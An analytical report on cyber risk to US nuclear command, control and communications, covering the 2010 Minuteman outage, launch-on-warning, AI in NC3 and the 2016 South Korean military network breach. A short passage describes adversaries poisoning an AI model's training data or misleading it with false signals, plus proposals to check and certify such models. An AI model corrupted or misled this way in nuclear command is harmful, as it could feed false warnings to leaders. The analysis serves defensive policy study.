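These principles conflict. During maintenance, workers use pins or switches that physically keep a missile from launching. Leaving these in place every day would make the force safer but less available, because a team would have to visit each silo before a launch, which could take minutes or hours. In 2010 such switches would have reassured the crews, since no command could have launched a missile while its switch was engaged.

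Maintenance also takes missiles out of service, because a missile under repair cannot cover its target. Borja therefore expects known software weaknesses to last longer in missiles than in ordinary computers.

She also asks how well the Air Force handles faults, since no one can eliminate them all. An organization should try to prevent faults, keep a fault in one part from spreading, and estimate how many remain. She considers the 2010 event a failure of both prevention and containment. A card came loose in a way the Air Force had known about for twelve years, and the fault spread from one computer to a whole squadron.

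### How launch policy raises the stakes

A fault is more dangerous when leaders have little time to understand it. US policy allows launch on warning, which in theory discourages a first strike by guaranteeing retaliation. Borja argues that the policy also leaves too little room for error.

Her example is a false alarm on June 3, 1980, when a screen at a Strategic Air Command post showed Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber pilots received orders to start their engines, and crews prepared land-based missiles for launch. But staff noticed that the number of incoming missiles was changing without any clear pattern. Investigators later blamed a failed computer chip.

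Warning crews now have many more signals to sort through. One US satellite system detects about 8,000 infrared events a year, or about 22 a day. Only about 200 of the 8,000 are missile launches. The crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report each event to higher command.

The 2010 outage lasted longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. If a false warning of attack had arrived during the outage, the president might have had to decide whether to retaliate before the launch crews had found the fault. The loss of contact with fifty missiles might also have looked like part of the attack.

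Borja recommends giving up launch on warning and expects that doing so would make computer failures less deadly. Without launch on warning, however, an attack might destroy missiles in their silos before anyone could launch them. Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, then a senior Air Force official for nuclear forces, rejected the idea that a false alarm could lead to a launch. He told VICE News that there were many levels of safeguards and that the missiles were "not on hair-trigger alert".

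### Security in the replacement missile

Sentinel will replace all 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs and upgrade their silos and control centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Government Cuts Could Impact Your Right to Information*. Borja urged the Pentagon to build security into Sentinel while it was still being designed. She cites a survey of safety-critical software which found that most errors are introduced during design but are found only in later testing, when they cost more to fix.

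Public debate has mostly been about how connected the new missile should be. Government Executive's *As America’s Nukes and Sensors Get More Connected* (2018) and *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) both warn that parts of the modernization increase cyber risk.

In December 2016 Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force's scientific advisory board, said that future nuclear weapons systems would be "network-connected" and "cyber-enabled". James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told VICE News that he could not see what advantage would justify the danger. A Pentagon report in 2017 also advised against networking new nuclear systems by default. Weinstein said it was too early to discuss what the next generation would look like.

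Andrew Futter, who studies nuclear cybersecurity at the University of Leicester, feared that staff would find new equipment harder to understand and could no longer end a false alarm with a repair as simple as pushing a card back in. His worry is fair, but spare parts for old equipment are scarce, and the 2010 failure happened on old computers. Borja also rejects the common argument that old computers are secure because they are old, noting that criminals distributed the first ransomware on floppy disks in 1989.

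Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Sentinel is more dependable. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the military regularly tests both the Minuteman missiles and the aircraft that can launch them, but keeps the performance figures classified.

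## Studies of cyber risk in nuclear command modernization

Sentinel is part of a much larger program to replace the equipment through which the United States commands its nuclear forces. The Pentagon announces what it is buying but not how well the equipment would withstand an intruder, so outside researchers have to judge the risk from public information. They mostly worry that an intruder could disable NC3 or mislead the people who rely on it, and worry less that one could use it to launch a missile. They disagree about how hard an intrusion would be and what governments should do.

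### Replacing NC3 in pieces

Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade of NC3's patchwork of equipment to the 1980s. The size of the network is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service attributes the figure of 250 systems to "some", without naming them. Cortino and Murphy cite the service but refer to "over 250 individual components". A workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), mentions more than 200 "programs of record", or approved purchasing programs. One program can buy many components, so the figures are not directly comparable.

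The replacements are also arriving piece by piece. The Space Force is developing new satellites to detect missile launches and others to carry messages during a nuclear war. The Air Force expects the E-4C, a new flying command post for the president, to enter service in the mid to late 2030s. The Navy's new E-130J will relay orders to submarines but will not launch land-based missiles, as the current aircraft can, so the Air Force has begun planning a separate replacement for that role. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for the E-4C, $1.2 billion for the submarine relay mission and $1.3 billion for the communications satellites.

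Congress and the Pentagon have tried several times to make someone responsible for all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Congress created an oversight council in the fiscal year 2014 defense law. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, the single operational commander for NC3. Congress later gave NC3 its own budget category and required a yearly assessment of its funding. Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser who wrote *On the Precipice* for the Federation of American Scientists, thinks too many organizations still share the work.

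Hays expects the growing risks to lie where old equipment meets new digital components, which is why divided responsibility matters for security. For example, if one service buys a satellite terminal and another buys the aircraft that carries it, each might protect its own equipment and assume the other has protected the connection.

The new equipment should let the military see more. The military already uses one example, Pathfinder, at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. Pathfinder can combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). The data used to stay in separate systems, so NORAD could not view it all together.

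Lindsay expects several benefits from digital systems of this kind. Staff can compare data from more sensors to tell true warnings from false ones. Networks can join many command centers, so that losing one matters less, and better cryptography can help people trust the orders they receive. But these systems also have a larger attack surface and can fail in more complicated ways. With 300 connected sensors, an intruder has more places to insert false data, although staff also have more sources to check it against.

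### What the studies rest on

The first of the main studies was *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), from Chatham House, a research institute in London. Unal and Lewis used published documents and news reports to list thirteen areas that might be open to attack, from communications between command centers to weather data. They did not estimate the probability of an attack on each area because they considered it hard to quantify. They recommended describing threats, weaknesses and consequences in words and working through scenarios for particular countries.

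Unal and Lewis counted at least 18 scenarios with an aggressor and a defender among the nine nuclear-armed countries, apparently by counting each country once in each role. Pairing each aggressor with every other country gives 9 × 8 = 72, before adding terrorists or criminals. Planners could not study all of these in detail, and Unal and Lewis found very little public information about any nuclear-armed country except the United States.

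Nunn's charity, NTI, brought together a group of former officials, retired officers and other experts in 2016 to discuss the threat and again in 2017 to analyze four scenarios. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) drew on these meetings, though members of the group did not have to agree with all of it. One member, Herbert Lin, published the book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* in 2021. He expected nuclear weapons systems to stay vulnerable whatever improvements engineers made, and concluded that governments would have to change their nuclear posture to compensate.

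Later studies focused on AI. In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists gathered 30 people from government, universities and think tanks for a one-day unclassified discussion. Mishra and Reiner wrote their primer for a workshop held that April by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Cortino and Murphy wrote a more general introduction to NC3 for the same institute a year later.

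| Study | Question | Basis | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unal and Lewis, 2018 | Where could someone interfere with nuclear weapons systems? | Published documents and news reports | False information could lead to an inadvertent launch |
| Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018 | Which attacks on US systems would have the worst consequences? | Expert meetings and four scenarios | Technical defenses are not enough, so nuclear policy has to change too |
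| Lindsay, 2019 | How do cyber operations affect nuclear risk? | Theory and published cases | Covert control is very hard, but attempts at intrusion could still cause escalation |
| Federation of American Scientists, June 2025 | Where might AI help or harm NC3? | One unclassified workshop | The United States has no known agreed way to judge proposed uses |
| Mishra and Reiner, September 2025 | What kinds of AI does NC3 use? | Published sources | Current tools do narrow supporting jobs, and their use is growing |
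| Federation of American Scientists, January 2026 | How should the United States modernize NC3 as AI improves? | Published sources and an imagined first strike | Resilience matters more than speed |
| Cortino and Murphy, May 2026 | How does US NC3 work, and what threatens it? | Published sources | New equipment will not be enough if governance falls behind |

Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them cite others. Unal and Lewis (2018) write that people believe Minuteman silos are particularly vulnerable, citing Blair's disputed article about internet connections at the silos. Hays (2026) cites Unal and Lewis when he describes the risks of joining old systems to new ones, so a reader might mistake his warning for independent confirmation of theirs.

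Classification keeps outside researchers from seeing what testers found when they tried to break in and what the government then fixed, which would be the most helpful evidence. Hays notes that even basic details of modern permissive action links are unavailable. Participants in the federation's workshop could not say whether the United States was considering generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for NC3. The former officials in NTI's group may have known more than they could publish, but readers can't tell which of their judgments rest on secret information.

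In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. It called for immediate action to find out whether the nuclear deterrent would survive such an attack. In 2018, however, the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review said that NC3 "remains assured and effective".

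Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer found the board more realistic and replied that the administration's assurance could be true only at the moment it was made. The board's statement and the review's are compatible, since the board was describing military computers in general and the review was describing NC3. But only the board published a finding unwelcome to the department it advises, which is some reason to give its statement more weight.

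### The difficulty of covert control

Lindsay makes the strongest case against assuming that a skilled intruder could take over NC3. The intruder would have to get in remotely, go unnoticed, learn how an unfamiliar system works and then make it do something specific. Most cyber operations take a long time, and the attacker may have to recruit an insider to learn enough about the target. Weapons designers can test one missile on a range and then trust others of the same design, but an attacker can't get that assurance for a custom-built intrusion.

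Nuclear forces are especially hard to hack because they use specialized, tightly controlled technology, and attackers are used to exploiting commercial products and shared networks. Lindsay also points out that hackers make mistakes. A single mistake may reveal an intrusion, and the victim can then repair or rearrange the network. An enemy planning to disable missiles during a war would therefore have to rely on access it might already have lost.

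Lindsay recommends backup sensors and communications, and equipment of different kinds, so that one method of attack does not work everywhere. The current mix of equipment has some of this protection by accident. Replacing it with equipment that uses the same internet protocols could remove some of that variety. Some of the difficulty of attacking the system that Lindsay described in 2019 may therefore depend on equipment that the Pentagon is now retiring.

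Unal and Lewis are more pessimistic. They call the likelihood of attempted attacks "relatively high and increasing" and argue that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every critical part at once. This does not refute Lindsay, because attempts can be common yet nearly always fail, and an intruder who finds one way into a network of 250 systems may still be far from any critical part.

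Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer raise a more serious difficulty for him by pointing out that an attacker may not need remote access. Someone could tamper with a component before the military receives it, or an employee could introduce malicious software deliberately or by accident. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds US warheads, has warned that buying parts abroad may pose risks to the weapons. Secure factories make many of the key weapon components, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer do not think it safe to assume the same of NC3 components.

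Tampering with a part in the factory avoids the need to break into the system later, but it makes a particular effect harder to achieve because the attacker may have to guess years ahead where the part will go and what other equipment will surround it. This makes tampering poorly suited to launching a chosen missile on a chosen day, and more useful for making equipment fail or making its owner doubt that it will work.

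### Disabling or misleading

NTI's group considered four possible attacks:

- Warning systems report a nuclear attack that is not happening.
- Leaders lose contact with their own forces or with a foreign government during a crisis.
- Someone puts a hidden flaw into nuclear weapons or related equipment.
- Thieves use a cyberattack to defeat the security around a weapon.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also discuss a forged launch order sent through a compromised command system. They judge this less credible than the other scenarios but say the risk may grow. They report that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system by 2018, and they argue mostly from accidents and attacks on civilian systems.

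They answer "Absolutely" to the question of whether a false warning could happen, and cite the faulty computer chip of 1980 and the sunlight that set off a false alarm in Soviet satellites in 1983. For lost communications, they cite the Minuteman failure of 2010 and a computer worm that shut down safety displays at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours in 2003. For theft, they cite the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, when an air base that stored US nuclear weapons lost power and the authorities detained its Turkish commander.

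These cases are good evidence of what a successful cyberattack would cause, but weaker evidence that one could succeed, because a chip that fails by chance does not have to get past any defenses. According to Hays, they also predate the Pentagon's guidance on using two independent kinds of sensor, which was a response to the 1980 alarm and a similar one in 1979. An intruder would now have to fake the same missile attack on both kinds of sensor.

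It is also unclear who would want to fake an attack. A country that made the United States believe it was under attack might provoke a real missile strike on itself. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore think that a terrorist group or some third party is the most plausible culprit, and that a hostile state is more likely to hide a real attack than to fake one. If Lindsay is right about the skill and intelligence required, though, the groups with the best motive are probably among the least able to do it.

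The motive for disabling an enemy's weapons is much clearer, and states have apparently acted on it. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War US program that combined electronic warfare with other methods to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies, and according to one account it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". He also mentions reports that Israel used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defenses in 2007 and that the United States may have interfered with North Korean missiles.

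Much of this evidence comes from press reports, and Syrian air defenses are not NC3. Still, it suggests that a capable state would be more likely to try to disable an opponent's nuclear forces than to trigger them.

An attacker could also do harm without disabling anything. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a false but believable claim to have put malicious software in a nuclear weapon might shake its owner's confidence as much as actual malicious software would. The difficulties Lindsay describes do not apply to such a claim, because making it requires no access. The owner might have to inspect many weapons to disprove it, perhaps during a crisis in which it could not take them out of service.

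### How an intrusion could start a war

If technicians find malicious code in a command network during a confrontation with another nuclear power, they may not know whether the intruder wanted to gather information, prepare an attack or keep open the option of attacking later. Leaders who fear that the code could disable their missiles may feel pressure to launch them while they still can. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider the most extreme version of this scenario the least likely, but they regard the discovery of a flaw during a crisis as more likely and more dangerous than an attacker exploiting it.

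Lindsay is also concerned about undetected intrusions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other can do. A cyber operation depends on secrecy, so one side may know that the balance has changed while the other does not. He argues that this can make a peaceful bargain impossible.

An invented example shows how. Two countries dispute something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost it 30 points. Each therefore expects

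0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20

from fighting, and both would prefer any deal that gave each of them more than 20. Now one country secretly disables many of the other's missiles. It believes that it has a 90% chance of winning and that war would cost it only 5 points, so it expects

0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85.

It will accept no less than 85 of the 100 points, while its rival, unaware of the sabotage, still insists on at least 20. These demands total 105, so no deal can satisfy both.

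A country that has disabled its rival's missiles through a network intrusion could explain why it is so confident, but the rival would then repair them. An intrusion is therefore a poor threat, because announcing access to an enemy's network usually means losing it, whereas a government can display a missile publicly and still use it. Lindsay concludes that disabling enemy weapons this way may limit the damage of a nuclear war while making one more likely.

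The argument depends on the intruder trusting its own sabotage, and Lindsay gives good reasons why it shouldn't. A government that saw even a 10% chance that its sabotage of a nuclear arsenal would fail might remain as cautious as before. The greatest danger seems to come from a leader who receives an overconfident report from his own hackers.

### Shared nuclear and conventional systems

Some satellites and other links carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. Armies have long attacked communications early in a conventional war, so an enemy might disrupt such a satellite only to slow the movement of ships and aircraft. The satellite's owner could mistake the disruption for the start of a nuclear attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think this confusion makes shared systems a source of escalation, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop had the same concern about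 AI-assisted attacks on conventional forces.

Governments may still want nuclear and conventional forces to share systems because this costs less and leaves fewer systems to maintain. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that some countries may share them deliberately, hoping that an enemy will not attack a conventional network if nuclear forces depend on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have encouraged similar caution by saying that an attack on American NC3 would be highly escalatory.

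This kind of deterrence works only if the attacker knows what the network carries. NTI's report notes that an adversary may not know how separate nuclear systems are from conventional ones, and an intruder could spread malicious software further than intended. There is therefore a fairly strong case that sharing raises the risk of escalation when the attacker is ignorant or careless, but with an attacker who knows the network well, sharing might either deter an attack or raise the risk of escalation.

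Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider two remedies. The first is for nuclear-armed countries to promise not to attack each other's nuclear communications, which the pair think would be hard to agree on while so many systems are shared, and impossible to verify. Lindsay says more bluntly that cyber arms control would require participants to promise not to lie. The second remedy is to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones and warn that attacking the nuclear ones would have serious consequences. Separation takes constant work because staff have to keep finding and removing unintended connections.

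American plans lean toward closer integration. The Pentagon wants to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Hays says that NC3 modernization must align with this effort and does not propose separating the two, but he insists that other goals must not weaken the safety and control of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has also looked for ways to use commercial systems in future NC3, which would make more companies partly responsible for its security.

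### AI and the time to decide

Both 2018 studies recommend giving leaders more time to decide, so they can check whether a warning is genuine. The military has also emphasized speed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner see this as a marked change, since the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly.

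Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop hoped that faster analysis by AI could give a president more time to think, but others thought that quick answers would encourage leaders to decide sooner. The workshop report recommends comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, such as changes to nuclear doctrine. It also found that much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI, which gives the government a chance to set the rules before the equipment is ready.

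The risk of using AI in NC3 depends on the task. The workshop's participants saw little danger in using it to predict when equipment will need repair, because people have time to check the prediction and can find out whether it was right. They were most worried about AI that advises on the use of nuclear weapons, where there is little real data and almost no time to check the advice. A third task, combining data for early warning, is already done by simpler programs that follow fixed rules.

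Hays warns that adding AI to nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) would give an enemy more ways to attack it. An enemy might corrupt a model's training data or mislead the model with false signals. He suggests using three independent AI systems. One would be in daily use, and the other two would be kept isolated until an alert, when staff would compare the recommendations of all three.

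The idea resembles using two kinds of sensor and has the same weakness. Three models trained on the same corrupted data could all give the same wrong answer. The isolated systems would also need current information to be useful in a crisis, so someone would have to connect them or carry the data in by hand.

The studies also differ on what kind of AI to plan for. Mishra and Reiner deliberately left out AI with general abilities at or above human level, because their workshop was about narrow tools. Hays thinks the equipment now being installed may still be in use when AI far exceeds human abilities (superintelligence), and says current designs are "wholly unprepared". Hays's horizon is more useful for equipment such as the E-4C, which will not be ready until the 2030s.

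### Audits and fail-safe reviews

Government reviewers have access to information that outside researchers lack. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), dated January 12, announced an audit of NC3 cybersecurity. The auditors will assess how effectively the Pentagon has acted to reduce cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems, though they may revise this aim during the audit. As of September 2026, the office's page for the audit gave no results.

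The public may learn only part of what the auditors find. In 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General released an unclassified summary of a report on the upkeep of early warning radars, and it could do the same with this audit. Even a complete and favorable audit would leave some of the main questions open, because the office set out to judge the department's precautions, and a policy could give the president too little time even if the network were well protected.

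In its defense law for fiscal year 2022, Congress required the Pentagon to arrange a broader, independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system. The review was meant to prevent cyber-related and other risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review endorsed this "Failsafe Review" the same year. In a later law, Congress required the department to base its NC3 defenses on the actual threats.

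The case for including AI in such reviews has grown stronger since then. In its defense law for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the ways crews confirm that an order is genuine. But the declaration gives reviewers no method for testing a model, and the Federation of American Scientists' workshop found no agreed US guidance or measures for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3.

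In 2026 Hays proposed a permanent national authority to certify every AI system meant for nuclear command, control and communications. Experts from the military, the intelligence agencies and outside government would set minimum standards for security, reliability and how well a system can explain its answers. The authority would oversee independent tests before the military used a system and review each stage of its introduction.

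Hays argues that existing oversight cannot handle systems that may change over time and give different answers to the same question. An AI model may behave differently after an update or when connected to new data sources, whereas a reviewer can examine a lock once and expect it to work the same way next year. He would therefore require a new certificate whenever the model or its surroundings changed materially, which could mean repeating the certification many times during the life of one aircraft or satellite.

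## Isolated military networks and the 2016 breach in South Korea

Many warnings about modernizing NC3 assume that older, isolated equipment was safer. South Korea's military also relied on isolation and kept classified plans on an internal network that it said outsiders could not reach. In 2016, intruders reached it using a server that distributed antivirus software. Critics of isolation can cite the breach as a failure of the whole approach, but defenders can reply that the network was never really isolated.

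### How the intruders got in

South Korea's defense ministry kept its internal network separate from the computers its staff used for the internet. In 2008, after reports that someone had collected military officials' email addresses, possibly for hackers, a ministry spokesman told reporters there was no cause for alarm. He said the internal network had no connection to the outside web "so that outsiders can't approach the internal network through the Internet." The Korea Times (2008) also reported that staff were told not to store military data on computers with web access.

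This arrangement protects against ordinary mistakes. If an officer opens an infected attachment on a computer with web access, the infection cannot reach the classified files. But computers on the internal network still need antivirus software. That software soon loses its value without updates, which come from a company outside the military.

The breach became public in October 2016, when Kim Jin-pyo, a member of the parliament's defense committee, said that malicious code had turned up on a "vaccine routing server", which distributed antivirus software. The server was at the military's cyber command, the unit that defends against hackers. According to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*, Kim thought it unlikely that the intruders had taken sensitive data, because the internal network was not directly connected.

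By December the ministry had investigated and found that intruders had taken military data, some of it confidential. It had earlier played down the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *South Korean defence ministry's cyber wing attacked by suspected North Korean hackers*. The malicious code had infected 3,200 computers, 700 of them linked to the internal network, Arab Times reported. The attack also affected the computer of the defense minister, Han Min-koo.

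Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies* gives the fullest public account of how the intruders got in. Military prosecutors concluded that they first broke into the company that supplied the antivirus software, then used what they learned there to enter the ministry's relay server. They also got into the Defense Integrated Data Center, which brings together information from the army, navy and air force. The internal network was connected to the internet at a point where the two should have been separate. The lawmaker Rhee Cheol-hee blamed this on a connection left in place after maintenance, while the government blamed its contractors.

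In October 2017, the government sued two companies for 5 billion won, one that had worked on the military network and one that had supplied the antivirus software. It accused them of joining the two networks and of failing to report the hacking after the police told them about it. A Seoul court ruled against the government. If the claim about the police was right, people outside the military knew that something was wrong and did not tell the military. A military that watches only its own network can easily miss a break-in at a supplier.

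### What they took

In October 2017 Rhee said that the intruders had taken 235 gigabytes of data. The data included Operational Plan 5015, the latest South Korean and US plan for all-out war with North Korea, and Operational Plan 3100, for responding to smaller provocations. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data* adds that Plan 5015 reportedly contained detailed procedures for killing the North Korean leadership.

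The authorities could identify the contents of only 53 gigabytes, or about 10,700 documents, leaving 182 gigabytes, or 77% of the total, unidentified, according to Gizmodo's *North Korea Reportedly Hacked US South Korean War Plans* (2017). If the unidentified documents were of similar size, there would be about 37,000 of them. A military in this position has to decide how many plans to rewrite without knowing which were stolen. Business Insider reported that the United States had repeatedly revised its military options for North Korea since the breach, but did not attribute the changes to the theft.

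The reported size of the leak and the names of the plans come mainly from Rhee. Courthouse News traces these figures to documents that the ministry gave him after a freedom of information request, while Korea JoongAng Daily attributes them to unnamed defense officials. The ministry had publicly confirmed a leak of confidential data, but it declined to comment on Rhee's claim, citing security, The Washington Times (2017) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* nevertheless says that South Korean officials "confirmed" the theft.

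Earlier accounts also described a less serious breach. In December 2016 military investigators said that the intruders had not stolen the information stored on the data center's server. A later report, IBTimes UK's *North Korean hackers accessed 'war plans' detailing US military response to conflict*, named an older plan, 5027, and quoted a ministry source who said the hackers had seen only portions of it. By then investigators had questioned 40 people. Governments have reasons to play down a breach, but the ministry may also have learned only gradually what had happened.

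None of these accounts describes interference with a weapon or an order, and the Council on Foreign Relations classifies the breach as espionage. The breach shows that intruders could reach a supposedly separate military network and copy data from it, but not that they could control weapons.

### The evidence against North Korea

South Korea blamed North Korea mainly because some of the internet addresses used in the attack were in the Shenyang area of China, where North Korean hackers had operated before, and because the malicious code resembled code from earlier attacks that investigators had attributed to them.

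North Korea called the accusation a "childish, slanderous ploy" to distract South Koreans from their president's political crisis. An article on one of its propaganda websites argued that real hackers would never expose their addresses, according to Stars and Stripes' *N. Korea denies involvement in cyberattack against South's military* (2016). This argument is weak because hackers do make mistakes, though an address is also weak evidence of who was using it.

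Park et al. (2017), in *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise*, judged the disclosed evidence that North Korea was responsible to be weak. They also criticized how South Korean organizations release information about attacks, which they said leads many people to question the conclusions. North Korea had an obvious motive and remains the most plausible culprit. The prosecutors may have had unpublished evidence, but outsiders have little with which to check the attribution.

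South Korea's Cyber Operations Command still struggles to identify attackers because they disguise their addresses and work through equipment in other countries, according to IntelliNews' *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025* (2026).

### The case for isolation

The strongest support for isolation comes from the people who run nuclear forces. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* reports that many senior US military leaders considered the cyber threat to the existing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system "fairly minimal". The essay attributes this more to how the system is wired than to the age of its equipment. Even new components are connected through an old design of dedicated lines that each link only two points.

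The difference is easy to see by counting connections. On a shared network of 50 computers where any machine can contact any other, there are

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

pairs that could exchange data. An intruder in one computer can try to reach the other 49. If that computer has only a dedicated line to one other, the intruder can try only that one. Real networks restrict who may contact whom, but they do so with settings that someone can get wrong, whereas a wire that does not exist needs no settings.

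This protection is shrinking with the move to internet protocols, which Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, described to Congress in 2014.

South Korea's recent figures also support isolation. Its military counted about 19,000 attempted cyberattacks in 2025, of which 18,792 were attempts to get administrator access to websites. An isolated network has no public website, so it avoids about 99% of the counted attempts. However, the count excludes undetected attempts, and one successful attack on a supplier can do more harm than thousands of failed attempts on a website.

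The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) made a more limited case for isolation. Its 24-member task force studied the problem for 18 months and sorted attackers into six tiers. Attackers in the bottom two tiers mostly use known weaknesses, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. The top two tiers are a few countries that can spend years and billions of dollars creating weaknesses in well-protected systems.

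The board thought that keeping the top two tiers of attackers out of every system was impossible and that trying would be unaffordable. Even the Pentagon's own small teams of test attackers, using tools from the internet, typically did so much damage that organizers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. The board therefore proposed isolating a small part of the conventional force from the rest, such as 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds. These aircraft would have no other missions, so that a president would still have working weapons besides nuclear ones after a major cyberattack.

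The board admitted that isolated aircraft would be slightly less capable on an ordinary day, because they could not use all the supporting networks that make US forces effective. An invented example shows why the price might be worth paying. Suppose that a connected aircraft has a value of 100 in normal conditions and 20 during a cyberattack, while an isolated one has a value of 95 in both. If *p* is the chance of a cyberattack, the isolated aircraft is the better choice when

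95 > 100 − 80*p*,

which means when *p* is above 6.25%. If isolation works less well, and a cyberattack cuts the isolated aircraft's value to 60, the chance has to be above about 11%. The case for isolating a few aircraft survives a good deal of doubt about how well isolation works.

The board was less sure about nuclear forces. The commanders who called the threat minimal may have been right, but in 2013 they did not have the tests to prove it. The military regularly checked the forces for reliability, but nobody had assessed most of the systems end to end against an attacker from the top two tiers. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question for land-based missiles.

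### What still crosses the gap

Isolation blocks attackers who depend on a network connection, but people still have to bring things in. According to the Defense Science Board, an infected flash drive led to a serious compromise of classified US military networks in 2008. Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010, crossed an air gap on a USB drive and destroyed Iranian centrifuges, according to *Air-Gapped But Not Safe*, an article by the security company Trout.

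Equipment can also be compromised even if it isn't connected to a network. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence collected every keystroke from 16 electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The Defense Science Board notes that the United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service told it.

Some isolated machines need outside data to do their jobs. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* gives the example of the computers that control how nuclear weapon parts are shaped. They have no direct internet connection, but someone has to program them, and they have to read designs from databases. If an intruder altered the designs, the parts could come out slightly wrong. Inspectors would probably catch the error, which suggests that checking what a machine produces can matter as much as isolating it.

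Suppliers are harder to check, because a customer expects their updates to change the software. In December 2020 the US Department of Energy dealt with malicious software from the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers had compromised a software supplier. The department said the infection had stayed on its business networks and had not reached its nuclear weapons work. The essay treats such assurances with caution, because security specialists often find that networks an organization describes as separate are connected.

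Refusing updates leaves a system without fixes, and even infrequent updates delay them. If technicians carry updates into an isolated system every 90 days, a new fix waits an average of 45 days to be installed. That delay is fairly safe if no attacker can reach the system, but dangerous if one is already inside. How often the owner updates the system therefore depends on how confident it is in the isolation. The same would be true of an AI model on a classified network.

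The South Korean researchers Kim and Park thought this confidence had been part of the problem. Kim worked at army headquarters. In *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security* (2017), they urged the military to give up its "blind faith" in the internal network. They wanted tighter control of military contractors and of the points where the internal network meets the internet. They expected such rules to suit a military organization better than relying on technical devices and physical barriers.

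It is hard to prove that believing the network was isolated made anyone less watchful. Kim Jin-pyo wrongly cited the separation as a reason to think the data was safe, but he was a lawmaker commenting on early reports, not the person watching the network. Investigators could not list most of the stolen data, which is perhaps better evidence, since better records of what left the network would presumably have helped them. Monitoring was still uneven years later. Inspectors had trouble finding weaknesses and early signs of attack because they had no standard checklist, according to Asia Economy's *Hackers Targeting Military Secrets... Majority from Chinese IP Addresses*.

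In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig made nine recommendations for coping with technology that is both useful and insecure. Networks help people work together but also make it easier to break in. Gathering data in one place makes work more efficient but increases what one intruder can steal. South Korea's data center had both the benefit and the risk because it served all three armed services.

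Danzig expected some cyber risk to remain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, his first goal was to keep it from growing so severe that the country would be unwilling or unable "to act on a decision fundamental to our national security". By that standard, a military can tolerate some insecurity in its payroll system but very little in the link that carries launch orders.

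### Official advice in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on applying "zero trust" to operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and doors. Under zero trust, a system keeps checking who is asking for access and does not trust a user or device merely for being on the internal network. The guidance lists 84 minimum and 21 advanced activities, according to Federal News Network's *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust* (2026).

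*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) followed in April, published by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, with co-authors including the Pentagon and the FBI. The paper advises operators to assume that a breach has already happened, and says that defending only the edge of a network is "no longer sufficient". If South Korea's military had worked on that assumption, it would have checked that each action by its antivirus server was legitimate, even though it had installed the server for protection.

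CISA and its partners also explain why old equipment is hard to defend this way. It may keep few records of its activity, and testing it for weaknesses can interrupt a service that has to run continuously. Some of it stays in use for decades, even after its maker has stopped fixing security flaws. CISA and its partners conclude that applying office-computer methods to such equipment unchanged is "neither reasonable nor feasible". This weakens the argument for old equipment, because even if few intruders can reach it, one who does may go unnoticed.

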